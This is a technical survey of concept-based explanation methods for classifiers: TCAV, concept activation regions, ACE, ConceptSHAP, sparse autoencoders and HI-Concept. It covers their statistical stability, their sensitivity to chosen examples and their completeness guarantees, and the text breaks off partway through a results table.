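The two general classifiers are sensitive to explicit abuse but not to implicit abuse, and they also detect explicit abuse more accurately. The Wikipedia classifier ranked a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one 74% of the time in a dataset where the abuse was mostly explicit, but only 64% of the time in one where it was mostly implicit.

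Random tweets score 0.00, whereas a meaningless concept should average 0.5 in Kim and colleagues' scores, so the two scales differ. This is probably because an average activation includes whatever all tweets have in common, while a linear classifier is trained to separate two sets. A score of 0.00 for implicit abuse therefore means that the concept has no more effect than random tweets do. Nejadgholi and colleagues list three possible causes of a zero: the concept was absent from the training data, it does not matter for the label, or its examples have too little in common.

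The scores behind the mean of 0.32 had a standard deviation of 0.44 over the 1,000 vectors, close to 0.47, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Roughly a third of the vectors must therefore have scored near 1 and most of the others near 0, so the result depended on which five tweets went into the average.

Nejadgholi and colleagues also adapted the score to single texts. They averaged a new tweet with two explicitly abusive ones and measured how far the score dropped, assuming that an implicit tweet would pull the vector away from explicit abuse. Adding the 3,000 lowest-scoring tweets to the Wikipedia classifier's training data raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.27 to 0.61 on the mostly implicit dataset. Choosing tweets by the classifier's low confidence raised it to 0.54 at best. They used the test data to pick the best number of added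 tweets for each method, so both figures are somewhat optimistic, but the comparison is good evidence that the scores are informative.

### Dependence on the chosen examples

The most basic objection to TCAV is that a vector labelled "acting" may stand for something else. The random examples matter as much as the concept examples here. One simple way to get a concept vector is to subtract the mean activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the expected vector is then

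E[v] = μ_C − μ_N

where μ_C and μ_N are the mean activations of the populations from which the concept and non-concept examples come. Any change in μ_N therefore moves the vector directly, although users choose the non-concept examples rather arbitrarily.

For example, suppose the first number of an activation rises when a text is about films, and the second rises when it is about acting. Activations for remarks about acting average (1, 1). If the random texts are film reviews, whose activations average (1, 0), the concept vector is (0, 1). If they are news articles, whose activations average (0, 0), the vector is (1, 1), which mixes acting with films in general. For a review with gradient (1, −0.5), the sensitivity is −0.5 with the first vector and +0.5 with the second.

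Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that the choice of contrast images matters in practice. They tested a skin-cancer classifier for 12 medical concepts, such as irregular streaks. With random images as the contrast, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, so some of the vectors meant almost nothing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with contrast images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. A concept vector's accuracy therefore needs to be checked on new examples before anyone interprets its score.

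TCAV scores can also mislead when concepts are related. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. For the class "striped triangles", the concept "red" got a high TCAV score. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it was unlikely to be relying on red. The vector for red had a high score because it resembled the vector for triangle. In film reviews, the vector for "acting" could similarly resemble the vector for "praise" if most of the collected remarks about acting are favourable.

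Kim and colleagues expected related concepts to have similar vectors and proposed contrasting them directly, for example by using remarks about plot as the non-concept examples for "acting". This gives a cleaner comparison, but the score then applies only to acting as opposed to plot. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether they overlap more than expected. This can reveal an overlap, but it cannot establish which of the two concepts the model uses.

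The choice of layer also affects the score. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' tests, a concept had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, though the linear classifiers for such concepts were over 93% accurate in every layer. They measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, where the influence is positive in half the layers and negative in the other half, to 1, where it has the same sign in all of them. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a selection of photographs, but 23% of the results for the artificial images and 14% for the photographs were at or below 0.5. They attribute the disagreement to layers representing different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

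### Noise in the direction of a concept vector

Even with well-chosen examples, the linear classifier may find the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues that a direction can separate the examples well without being the one along which the concept changes the activation, because the classifier also uses unrelated signals to cancel noise.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let c be 1 if a text is about acting and 0 otherwise, let d be unrelated noise, and let the activation be (c + d, d). Subtracting the second number from the first gives c, so the best separating direction is (1, −1). But adding the concept to a text changes its activation by (1, 0). For a gradient of (1, 2), the sensitivity is −1 along the separating direction and +1 along (1, 0).

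The paper's remedy is a pattern-based vector, which Schnoor and colleagues show is the difference of means described above. In this example the vector is (1, 0), because the noise has the same mean in both sets. The remedy doesn't help if the unrelated signal is more common among the concept examples, as with the news articles.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that different ways of computing the vector gave very similar results. A possible explanation from Schnoor and colleagues is that ridge regression, a common linear classifier that penalizes large weights, gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means when the penalty is strong. The two findings may therefore reflect different settings.

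### How stable the vectors and scores are

Because TCAV uses random examples, two people who test the same model for the same concept can reach different conclusions. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a case in which one run gives a score of 0.7 and another gives 0.5. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

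They tested this with 10 to 300 random examples on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. For text, they used a BERT-based sentiment classifier and a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and defined concepts for film reviews with lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. The vectors became more stable at about the predicted rate in every case, but the same numbers may not hold for much larger language models.

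In most settings, by contrast, the variance of the TCAV scores stayed about the same as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. The score counts only the sign of each input's sensitivity, and a tiny error in the vector can flip that sign for a borderline input.

In the example with four reviews, suppose the third gradient is (4, −3). Its sensitivity to the exact vector (0.6, 0.8) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Any estimate of the vector will be slightly off, and if the errors are symmetric, the sensitivity is positive half the time. The score is then 1 or 0.75 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1/64 however small the errors are. An exact zero is unlikely in practice, but an input whose sensitivity is near zero behaves much the same way until N is very large.

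Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance of the score by s. When the supply of random examples is fixed, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of examples each to get a stable score, and a single large run to get a stable vector. Another option is to report the mean sensitivity, whose variance does fall as 1/N because it depends on the vector and not on signs.

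None of this reduces the uncertainty from the concept examples, which Wenkmann and Garreau hold fixed. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the vector as

Cov(v) = Σ_N / n_N + Σ_C / n_C

where Σ_N and Σ_C describe how much the activations vary within the non-concept and concept groups, and n_N and n_C are the numbers of examples. More random texts shrink only the first term. Concept examples are harder to come by, with an average of about 50 per concept in one widely used image collection, so the second term can easily become the larger one. Repeating the whole test with a fresh set of concept examples would show how much it matters.

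### Concepts that do not lie in one direction

TCAV assumes that one direction can represent a concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that there is no reason to expect this, because the network wasn't trained to separate the concept from everything else. The paper's example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its last layers have to separate the four classes, but they don't have to separate striped animals from plain ones.

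If tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), then no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Both pairs average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. Something similar could happen with "acting" if praise for actors and complaints about them have very different activations.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They start from a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is large when two activations are close together, and define the concept density at an activation h as

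ρ(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ κ(h, qᵢ)

where p₁, …, pₙ are the activations of examples with the concept and q₁, …, qₙ those of examples without it. The density is positive where examples of the concept dominate. To avoid comparing each new input with every example, they fit a support vector classifier with the same kernel, and call the area it assigns to the concept the concept activation region, R. The class-level score is

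TCAR = |{x ∈ Xₖ : Φ(x) ∈ R}| / |Xₖ|

They tested both methods on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, and compared the scores with the share of examples in each class that had the concept according to human annotations. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. The regions also identified concepts in new examples more accurately than linear classifiers did.

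However, this comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how often a concept occurs in a class, while TCAV estimates how the class score responds to it. The formula for TCAR contains neither a gradient nor hₖ, so the TCAR score would be the same even if the later layers did not use the concept at all. Regions are thus a good way to test whether a layer represents a concept, but they do not show whether the prediction depends on it.

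Concept gradients, which Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe, drop the assumption of a single direction but still measure sensitivity. A second model g learns to predict the concept from the activation, and need not be linear. For one concept, the formula reduces to

CG(x) = ∇g · ∇hₖ / ‖∇g‖²

with both gradients taken at Φ(x). The gradient of g does the job of the concept vector but can point in a different direction for each input. The price is that the result now depends on how well g has learned the concept around each input, and not just on one boundary.

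### Attacks on the examples

A person who wants a particular result can also manipulate the test without changing the classifier. Brown and Kvinge showed that small changes to the concept images can make a relevant concept look irrelevant (stripes for zebras) or an irrelevant one look important (corgis for honeycombs). They call the concept examples a single point of failure, because a small set of them affects the explanation of every input. Changes designed for one network often worked on others.

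Repeated runs don't protect against this. Brown and Kvinge used 70 different sets of random images, and the effect remained because every run included the altered concept images. Schnoor and colleagues also showed that manipulating the concept vector can raise or lower the scores of several classes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar report that explanations based on regions are robust to adversarial perturbations. According to Gupta and Narayanan, the variant Adversarial TCAV averages vectors from several linear classifiers, which makes it less sensitive to the random examples and can prevent attacks. With either proposed defence, users still need to know where the examples came from.

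Words cannot change by imperceptible amounts as pixels can, so these attacks do not carry over directly to text. But a company that wanted its classifier to look insensitive to some concept could try several sets of example texts and report only the one whose score suggests the least sensitivity. Publishing the examples and letting someone else collect a second set would make this much harder.

Even honest and careful users learn only about the concepts they think to test. If a film-review classifier relies on star ratings quoted in the text and nobody collects examples of quoted ratings, no TCAV score will reveal this reliance.

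## Finding concepts in a model's own activations

Researchers can search a model's activations for concepts instead of testing concepts that someone has already thought of. Some methods group pieces of input that the network represents in similar ways, and others look for directions in the activations that carry the information the network uses to make predictions. These methods don't need examples of each concept collected beforehand, but a person still has to look at the results and decide what each concept means.

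### Clustering pieces of images

An early method of this kind, ACE, explains one class of an image classifier at a time. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied it to 100 classes of photographs in four steps:

1. Segment: cut each of 50 images of the class into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from patches of texture to whole objects.
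2. Embed: resize each segment, run it through the network and record its activation at one layer.
3. Cluster: sort the activations into 25 clusters, keep the 40 segments nearest each centre, and drop clusters that are too small or come from only a few images.
4. Score: use the segments of each remaining cluster as the concept examples for TCAV.

For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. Participants in their tests found the clusters coherent, but the search sometimes produced near-duplicates as separate concepts, such as wavy, calm and shiny water.

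"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations", which introduced ACE, leaves text for future work because grouping raw features into meaningful pieces is simpler for images. For text, phrases or sentences could replace image segments. A more general problem is that ACE scores each concept separately. Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient to explain the model's predictions.

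### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues therefore measure how much of a model's accuracy remains when its later layers receive only information about the concepts. They divide an input into parts x₁, …, x_T, which are runs of ten consecutive words in their experiment on film reviews. Let φ(xₜ) be the activation for one part, scaled to length 1, and let c₁, …, cₘ be the concept vectors. The score of part xₜ for concept j is

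vⱼ(xₜ) = φ(xₜ) · cⱼ if this is at least β, and 0 otherwise

They then scale the m scores of each part to length 1 and join the results for all parts into one list, v(x). For film reviews they set the threshold β to 0.3. A phrase with inner products of 0.6 and 0.2 gets the scores (0.6, 0), which become (1, 0) after scaling. A phrase with inner products of 0.35 and 0.2 also gets (1, 0). When only one concept passes the threshold, the scaled scores therefore show which concept it is but not how strongly it is present.

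A small network g turns these scores back into an activation, and the model's own later layers, h, turn that activation into a prediction. The completeness of the concepts is

η(c₁, …, cₘ) = (A_c − a) / (A_f − a)

where A_c is the highest accuracy that h(g(v(x))) can reach with any g, A_f is the accuracy of the full model, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a g with two layers and 500 hidden units, and leave h unchanged. A completeness of 0 means that the concept scores support nothing better than guessing, and 1 means that they support predictions as accurate as the model's.

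For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy and two equally common labels, a completeness of 0.97 means that the version built from concepts has an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.888. But this is accuracy against the true labels, and an explanation should match the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. The model and the version built from concepts could disagree on as few as 1.2% of reviews or as many as 21.2%, depending on how much their errors overlap. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) measure agreement directly by replacing the activation with its reconstruction from the concepts and counting how often the model's prediction stays the same.

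A few concepts can also pass on more information than it seems, because v(x) has a separate score for each concept in each part of the input. For a review with 50 parts, four concepts give 200 scores, and g can use all of them.

### Searching for complete concepts

To find the concepts, Yeh and colleagues adjust the concept vectors and g together so as to maximize

log P(y | v(x)) + λ₁N − λ₂D

Here P(y | v(x)) is the probability that h and g together give to the correct label y, and the other two terms are

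N = (1 / mK) Σₖ Σ_{xₜ ∈ Tₖ} φ(xₜ) · cₖ

D = (1 / m(m − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} cⱼ · cₖ

where Tₖ is the set of the K parts of training examples that lie nearest to concept vector cₖ. N increases as each vector moves towards its nearest examples. Without it, a vector could end up in a region of activation space that no real phrase comes close to, leaving nothing to look at when someone tries to name the concept. Subtracting D pushes the vectors apart so that they don't all represent the same thing. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were both 0.1 for film reviews.

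They tested the search on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. When matched as well as possible to these five shapes, the concept vectors identified whether a shape was present with an average accuracy of 0.98. ACE reached 0.74, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, reached 0.88. PCA preserves much of the activation, but h can turn a small difference between two activations into a large difference in output, so the directions with the most variation may not matter most for predictions.

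The search needs no concept labels, but it does use the class labels, so it could find a direction that only duplicates a label and explains nothing. In a classifier with two labels, for example, a single direction along which the score for "negative" rises could have a completeness near 1. Neither N nor D rules this out, because phrases near such a direction can be very similar to one another.

### Dividing completeness among concepts

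Completeness describes a set of concepts as a whole. To score individual concepts, Yeh and colleagues use ConceptSHAP, which gives each concept its Shapley value: the amount it adds to completeness, averaged over all orders of adding the concepts. Because completeness covers the whole dataset, this is a global score. The formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the completeness of the full set.
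- Symmetry: two concepts that always contribute equally get the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the completeness measure is a weighted sum of two measures, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores under those measures.

Calculating η from the examples of one class gives class-level scores, whose average, weighted by class size, is the global score.

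An exclusive-or rule shows why it helps to score concepts in combination. Suppose a classifier labels a remark favourable if exactly one of two things is true: its wording is complimentary, or its writer is being sarcastic. Sarcasm then reverses the meaning of both compliments and complaints. If each concept is present in half of the remarks, independently of the other, the completeness values are:

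| Concepts known | Best accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0 |
| Complimentary wording only | 50% | 0 |
| Sarcasm only | 50% | 0 |
| Both | 100% | 1 |

Each concept adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

A first-order test such as TCAV, which measures only the slope of the output, can miss both concepts. With s and t as the strengths of the two concepts, the simplest function that follows the rule is

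F(s, t) = s + t − 2st

Its slope in the direction of s is 1 − 2t, which is +1 without sarcasm and −1 with it. Half of the favourable remarks are sincere compliments and half are sarcastic complaints, so the mean sensitivity is 0. The TCAV score for complimentary wording is 0.5, the same as expected for an unrelated concept.

Like Shapley values for words, ConceptSHAP gives both concepts credit but does not show that they work only in combination. Two concepts that each contributed half of the completeness on their own would also score 0.5 each.

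### Four concepts in film reviews

Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer convolutional network they trained on 37,500 IMDB reviews. The network classified 90% of 12,500 test reviews correctly. They searched for four concepts and obtained a completeness of 0.97.

To interpret each concept, they looked at the 500 phrases nearest its vector. They also added five of these, chosen at random, to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, where higher values are more positive. Without added phrases, the average was 0.516.

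| Concept | Some frequent words (count in 500 phrases) | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst (168), awful (42), waste (34) | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not (58), too (23), never (14) | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies (19), like (18), see (16) | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent (50), perfectly (19), wonderful (19) | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The search also found "2" (16 times) and "1" (12 times) among the frequent words for concept 2. Yeh and colleagues interpret these numbers as very low ratings quoted in the reviews. A person might not have thought to test for them.

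The importance scores and the effects of the added phrases rank the concepts differently. Concept 2 has the highest score, but phrases from concept 1 lower the average prediction by 0.413, compared with 0.152 for concept 2. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 picks up mild criticism that concept 1 misses, and so adds more to completeness. That is plausible, since a concept can decide the classification of many borderline reviews without having a strong effect on any of them. The test with added phrases also does little to distinguish the effect of a concept from the effect of its words, because phrases containing "worst" would probably lower the prediction however they were selected.

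The four scores add up to 0.901, but under the efficiency axiom they should add up to 0.97. Yeh and colleagues do not explain the gap. They state in the appendix that they estimated the Shapley values by regression, using KernelSHAP, so estimation error may be the cause. Shapley values add up to the difference between the value of the full set and the value of the empty set, so the gap could also arise if completeness was not exactly zero without any concepts. An exact calculation would have been possible because four concepts have only 16 subsets, though each subset needs its own completeness score.

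Concept 3 is hard to name. Its most frequent word, "movies", occurs only 19 times in 500 phrases, while "worst" occurs 168 times for concept 1. The phrases nearest to concept 3 include one about waiting for *Return of the Jedi* and another about a character's crush. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the concept concerns plot, without direct praise or criticism, but they also group it with the positive concepts. A reader who saw only "movies", "like", "see", "movie" and "love" would probably not guess "plot".

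The other three concepts are easier to name, but they resemble degrees of approval more than themes such as acting. From 1 to 4, the concepts run roughly from strong criticism to strong praise. Saying that the classifier calls reviews negative because they contain strong or mild criticism is accurate but not very informative. The concepts may follow the labels this closely because they were optimized for completeness, since a direction that separates the labels helps to recover them.

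### Sparse autoencoders

This network was small even in 2019, and four concepts cannot describe what a modern language model represents. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used sparse autoencoders, which can search for tens of thousands of concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce another model's activations from a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, it turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z and then into a reconstruction x̂:

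z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_E and W_D and the constants b_E and b_D to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each column of W_D is a concept vector, usually called a feature. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero.

Suppose an autoencoder has three concept vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The activation equals exactly 1.2 times the first vector plus 1.6 times the second, but it also equals exactly 2 times the third. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the description with a single concept.

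This example has three concepts in a two-dimensional space. Researchers expect something similar in large networks because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. The small set of concept vectors in ConceptSHAP could not capture such a structure.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the method to a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Its activations have 768 numbers, and their autoencoder has 6,144 features. They allow exactly eight features to be active for each token, instead of penalizing the sum of the strengths. One feature responds to sports statistics.

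Reading through all 6,144 features is impractical, so Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that ranks them by the model's predictions and errors. For example, a user can rank features by the percentage of the articles activating each one that belong to science and technology but that the model labels as business. This is a good way to find possible causes of an error, but it shows only that the feature and the error occur together, and a feature can predict an output without influencing it.

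The training objective for a sparse autoencoder does not include the classifier's output, so many features may be irrelevant to the classification. Le Bail and colleagues address this by training the autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the model's predictions from a subset of the features. They also limit how often each feature can be active, because some features had been active on a very large share of the texts.

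Le Bail and colleagues compared this version with four other methods, including ConceptSHAP and Zhao and colleagues' method, on seven language models and four classification datasets. Its concepts were sparser and more coherent, but it ranked second on how much removing a concept affected the predictions. They measured coherence by the similarity of the sentences that activate a concept, as judged by a separate language model. This measure is reproducible, unlike human ratings, but it can miss a theme shared by otherwise very different sentences.

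### How features get labels

A feature starts as an unlabeled column of numbers. Because there are too many features for people to label, researchers usually give a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and ask it for a short description. They then test the description on new texts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used up to 15 texts to obtain each description and 100 to test it, half of which activated the feature. A language model used only the description to predict which texts activated the feature, and its accuracy was the feature's interpretability score, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

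The test is useful because it penalizes descriptions that sound convincing but do not predict when the feature is active. But a description that is too broad can score well, because the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. If a feature responds to complaints about acting, the label "film criticism" would distinguish most of its texts from random web pages. Using film reviews that don't activate the feature for comparison would make the test harder. The score also does not show whether the model uses the feature for anything.

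People also struggle to work out a feature's meaning by hand. In a pilot study, Kerrigan and colleagues gave their tool to five doctoral students familiar with sparse autoencoders. Some had trouble reproducing a feature's behaviour with their own test cases. One reason is that a feature's activation on a few words can depend on the rest of the article, so copying only those words into the tool may give a different result. Some participants also doubted the quality of the autoencoders.

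### Evaluations of sparse autoencoders

Developers usually compare sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues found that this accuracy does not reliably predict how useful an autoencoder is. They tested over 200 autoencoders of seven types with eight measures, mainly on a language model with two billion parameters. One type, which learns features at several levels from broad to narrow, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. On several of the tasks, methods that don't use sparse autoencoders did even better.

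An autoencoder's sparsity penalty can distort the concepts it learns, a problem known as feature absorption. Every complaint about acting is also a complaint, so it would naturally activate two features, "complaint" and "acting complaint". The autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by learning "acting complaint" and "complaint, except about acting". Someone who labels the second feature "complaint" will then wrongly expect it to respond to complaints about acting. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a feature for words beginning with S responds to all but an arbitrary 5% of them. In most types of autoencoder, absorption got worse as the number of features grew.

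Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately has also found the right features. They created artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 features at a time from a known set of 3,200. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%.

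The features that the autoencoders found were almost all among the most common ones. This matters for explanation because a rare feature may decide the predictions in which it occurs, even though it contributes little to the average reconstruction error. For example, a film-review classifier might rely on quoted ratings in only a few reviews, and an autoencoder could reconstruct the classifier's activations well without having a feature for those ratings.

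For real language models, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared normal autoencoders with restricted versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions came close on all four measures:

| Measure | Normal | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
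| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is strong evidence that features do not need to be fully trained to do well on these measures. It does not show that random features are just as good, because in the version that came closest to normal autoencoders, the concept vectors could still move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher. That limit lets a vector reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to its starting direction. In the main model tested, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the vectors had plenty of room to learn.

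Keeping the concept vectors completely fixed made the results clearly worse on some measures. Reconstruction fell to 0.58, and the score for changing single facts was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for normal autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a judgment of sparse autoencoders in general.

The features an autoencoder finds can also vary with its random starting values and training settings, according to earlier work that Korznikov and colleagues cite. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Two people explaining the same classifier could therefore get different lists of concepts, even if their autoencoders reconstruct the activations equally well. Training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that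 recur would be a simple precaution.

### What accurate reconstruction guarantees

Accurate reconstruction limits how much information about the model's output the concepts can lose, though it does not show that they are the right concepts. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove this limit for any method with an encoder E, which turns activations into concept scores, and a decoder D, which turns the scores back into activations. Sparse autoencoders fit this description directly. ACE fits if the encoder assigns each segment to a cluster and the decoder returns the cluster's centre. TCAV has no decoder, so the guarantee does not cover it.

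As before, let the model be f(x) = h(Φ(x)). Write RMSE for the root mean square difference between two functions over the inputs. Then

min_q RMSE(f, q∘E∘Φ) ≤ RMSE(f, h∘D∘E∘Φ) ≤ L × RMSE(Φ, D∘E∘Φ)

where ∘ means applying one function after another, starting from the right. The three quantities are:

- the error of the best possible function q that predicts the model's outputs from the concept scores
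- the error in the outputs when the later layers receive the reconstructed activation
- the reconstruction error times L, where L is the most that h can magnify the difference between two activations

The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and applying h is one choice of q. The second follows from the definition of L. For example, if L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the output error is at most 0.3, and some function of the concept scores does at least as well.

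Kůr and colleagues define completeness by how well the concepts recover the model's outputs, whereas Yeh and colleagues use accuracy against the true labels. Under Kůr and colleagues' newer definition, a set of concepts does not score higher for predicting the true label when the model predicts a different one. It also allows any function q, so it measures the information in the concept scores without depending on the model's later layers.

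An experiment tested the bounds on an image classifier, using five methods of finding concepts and between 5 and 50 concepts. The actual output error was about a quarter of the upper bound at the layer just before the final one, and about a tenth at an earlier layer. The bound is loose partly because it assumes that reconstruction errors point in the direction to which h is most sensitive, whereas most errors in the experiment pointed in directions that affected the output less.

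The framework also covers how much each concept contributes to a single prediction. If D and h are both affine, meaning each computes weighted sums plus constants, the contributions and a fixed baseline add up exactly to the output computed from the reconstruction. This holds whether one measures a contribution by adding the concept to the baseline, by removing it from the full set, or by multiplying its gradient by its score. For a nonlinear decoder, the upper bound on the error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was too weak to be of much use.

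These guarantees apply regardless of what the concepts mean. Suppose two concept scores, a for acting and b for plot, allow a perfect reconstruction. Replacing them with a + b and a − b loses no information, because a decoder can recover a and b from the new scores. The pairs are equally complete, but "acting minus plot" is not a theme anyone would look for in a review. A sparsity penalty would favour a and b if most reviews discussed only one of the two themes, and a + b and a − b if acting and plot usually appeared together with equal strength.

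## Checking whether a concept changes the model's predictions

Completeness measures how well concept scores predict a model's output, but a concept can predict the output well without influencing it. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the phrase "hot mess". A film-review classifier treats "mess" as a sign of a negative review, and "hot" often appears next to it. A search for concepts might therefore present "weather", represented by the word "hot", as a reason for negative labels. In the paper's illustration, removing "directing" from a review lowers the probability of a negative label from 90% to 60%, while removing "weather" leaves it at 90%.

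A concept can have high completeness even if changing it never affects the model's predictions. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers: z is 1 if the review contains a complaint, and e is 1 if it contains the word "hot". The later layers output z and ignore e, so changing e never changes the output. Half of the reviews contain complaints, the classifier is always right, and e equals z in 90% of reviews. Guessing the label from e alone is therefore right 90% of the time, which gives e a completeness of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

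### Treatment effects and impact

To find out whether the model uses a concept, one has to change the concept and see what happens. Statisticians describe such experiments with two quantities, the individual treatment effect (ITE) and the average treatment effect (ATE):

ITE(x) = E[y | x, do(T = 1)] − E[y | x, do(T = 0)]

ATE = average of ITE(x) over all cases x

Here x is a case, y is the outcome, and T is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. The notation do(T = 1) means setting T to 1, rather than selecting cases where it was already 1. In medicine, nobody can observe an individual effect directly, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A trained classifier is easier to study, because anyone can run it on the same review with and without a change.

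Zhao and colleagues treat the removal of a concept as the treatment. The impact of concept c on input x is

I(c, x) = (output for x without c) − (output for x with c)

In the illustration, the impact of "directing" on the probability of a negative label is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. If removing a concept lowered this probability by 0.3 in half of the reviews and raised it by 0.3 in the rest, the average effect would be zero. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues average the absolute values, which show the size of an effect but not its direction.

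A concept can have zero impact on the prediction for a review even when the model uses that concept. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if the review criticizes the acting or the plot. If a review criticizes both, removing either criticism alone leaves the label unchanged, and only removing both would show that the classifier uses them.

### How HI-Concept works

HI-Concept, the method that Zhao and colleagues released as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2024, searches for concepts with high impact. It keeps the basic design of ConceptSHAP, so the prediction from the concept scores v(x) is again h(g(v(x))). Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

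L = L_rec + L_reg + λₑL_enc + λ_cL_cau

The reconstruction loss compares the prediction from the concept scores with the model's original prediction:

L_rec = −Σ_b h(Φ(x))_b log h(g(v(x)))_b

where b runs over the labels. This loss rewards agreement with the model even when the model is wrong.

The regularization loss is −λ₁N + λ₂D, where N and D are the same terms as in ConceptSHAP.

The auto-encoding loss compares the activations themselves, each with d numbers:

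L_enc = (1/d) ‖Φ(x) − g(v(x))‖²

Its purpose is to keep the output of g meaningful, so that removing a concept from the scores is a sensible experiment.

The causal loss rewards impact:

L_cau = −Σ_{c ∈ S} Σₓ |h(g(v(x) with c set to 0)) − h(g(v(x)))|

where S is a random set of concepts. Because of the minus sign, training increases the change that each removal causes.

Accurate reconstruction and high impact conflict, so Zhao and colleagues switch on the causal loss only halfway through training. From then on, g stays fixed and only the concept vectors change. After training, they discard concepts with an impact close to zero.

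### Results of the removal test

Zhao and colleagues evaluate the concepts by setting one concept score to zero at a time and measuring the change in recovered accuracy and the average absolute change in the output probabilities. Recovered accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the concept scores lead to the same label as the original model. They used IMDB film reviews and AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, BERT, and the language models T5 and Llama-7B, which generate their answers as text. Each method had ten concepts.

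| Dataset and model | Recovered accuracy: ConceptSHAP | Recovered accuracy: HI-Concept | Change after removal: ConceptSHAP | Change after removal: HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small transformer | 84.36% | 88.78% | 1.30 | 11.06 |
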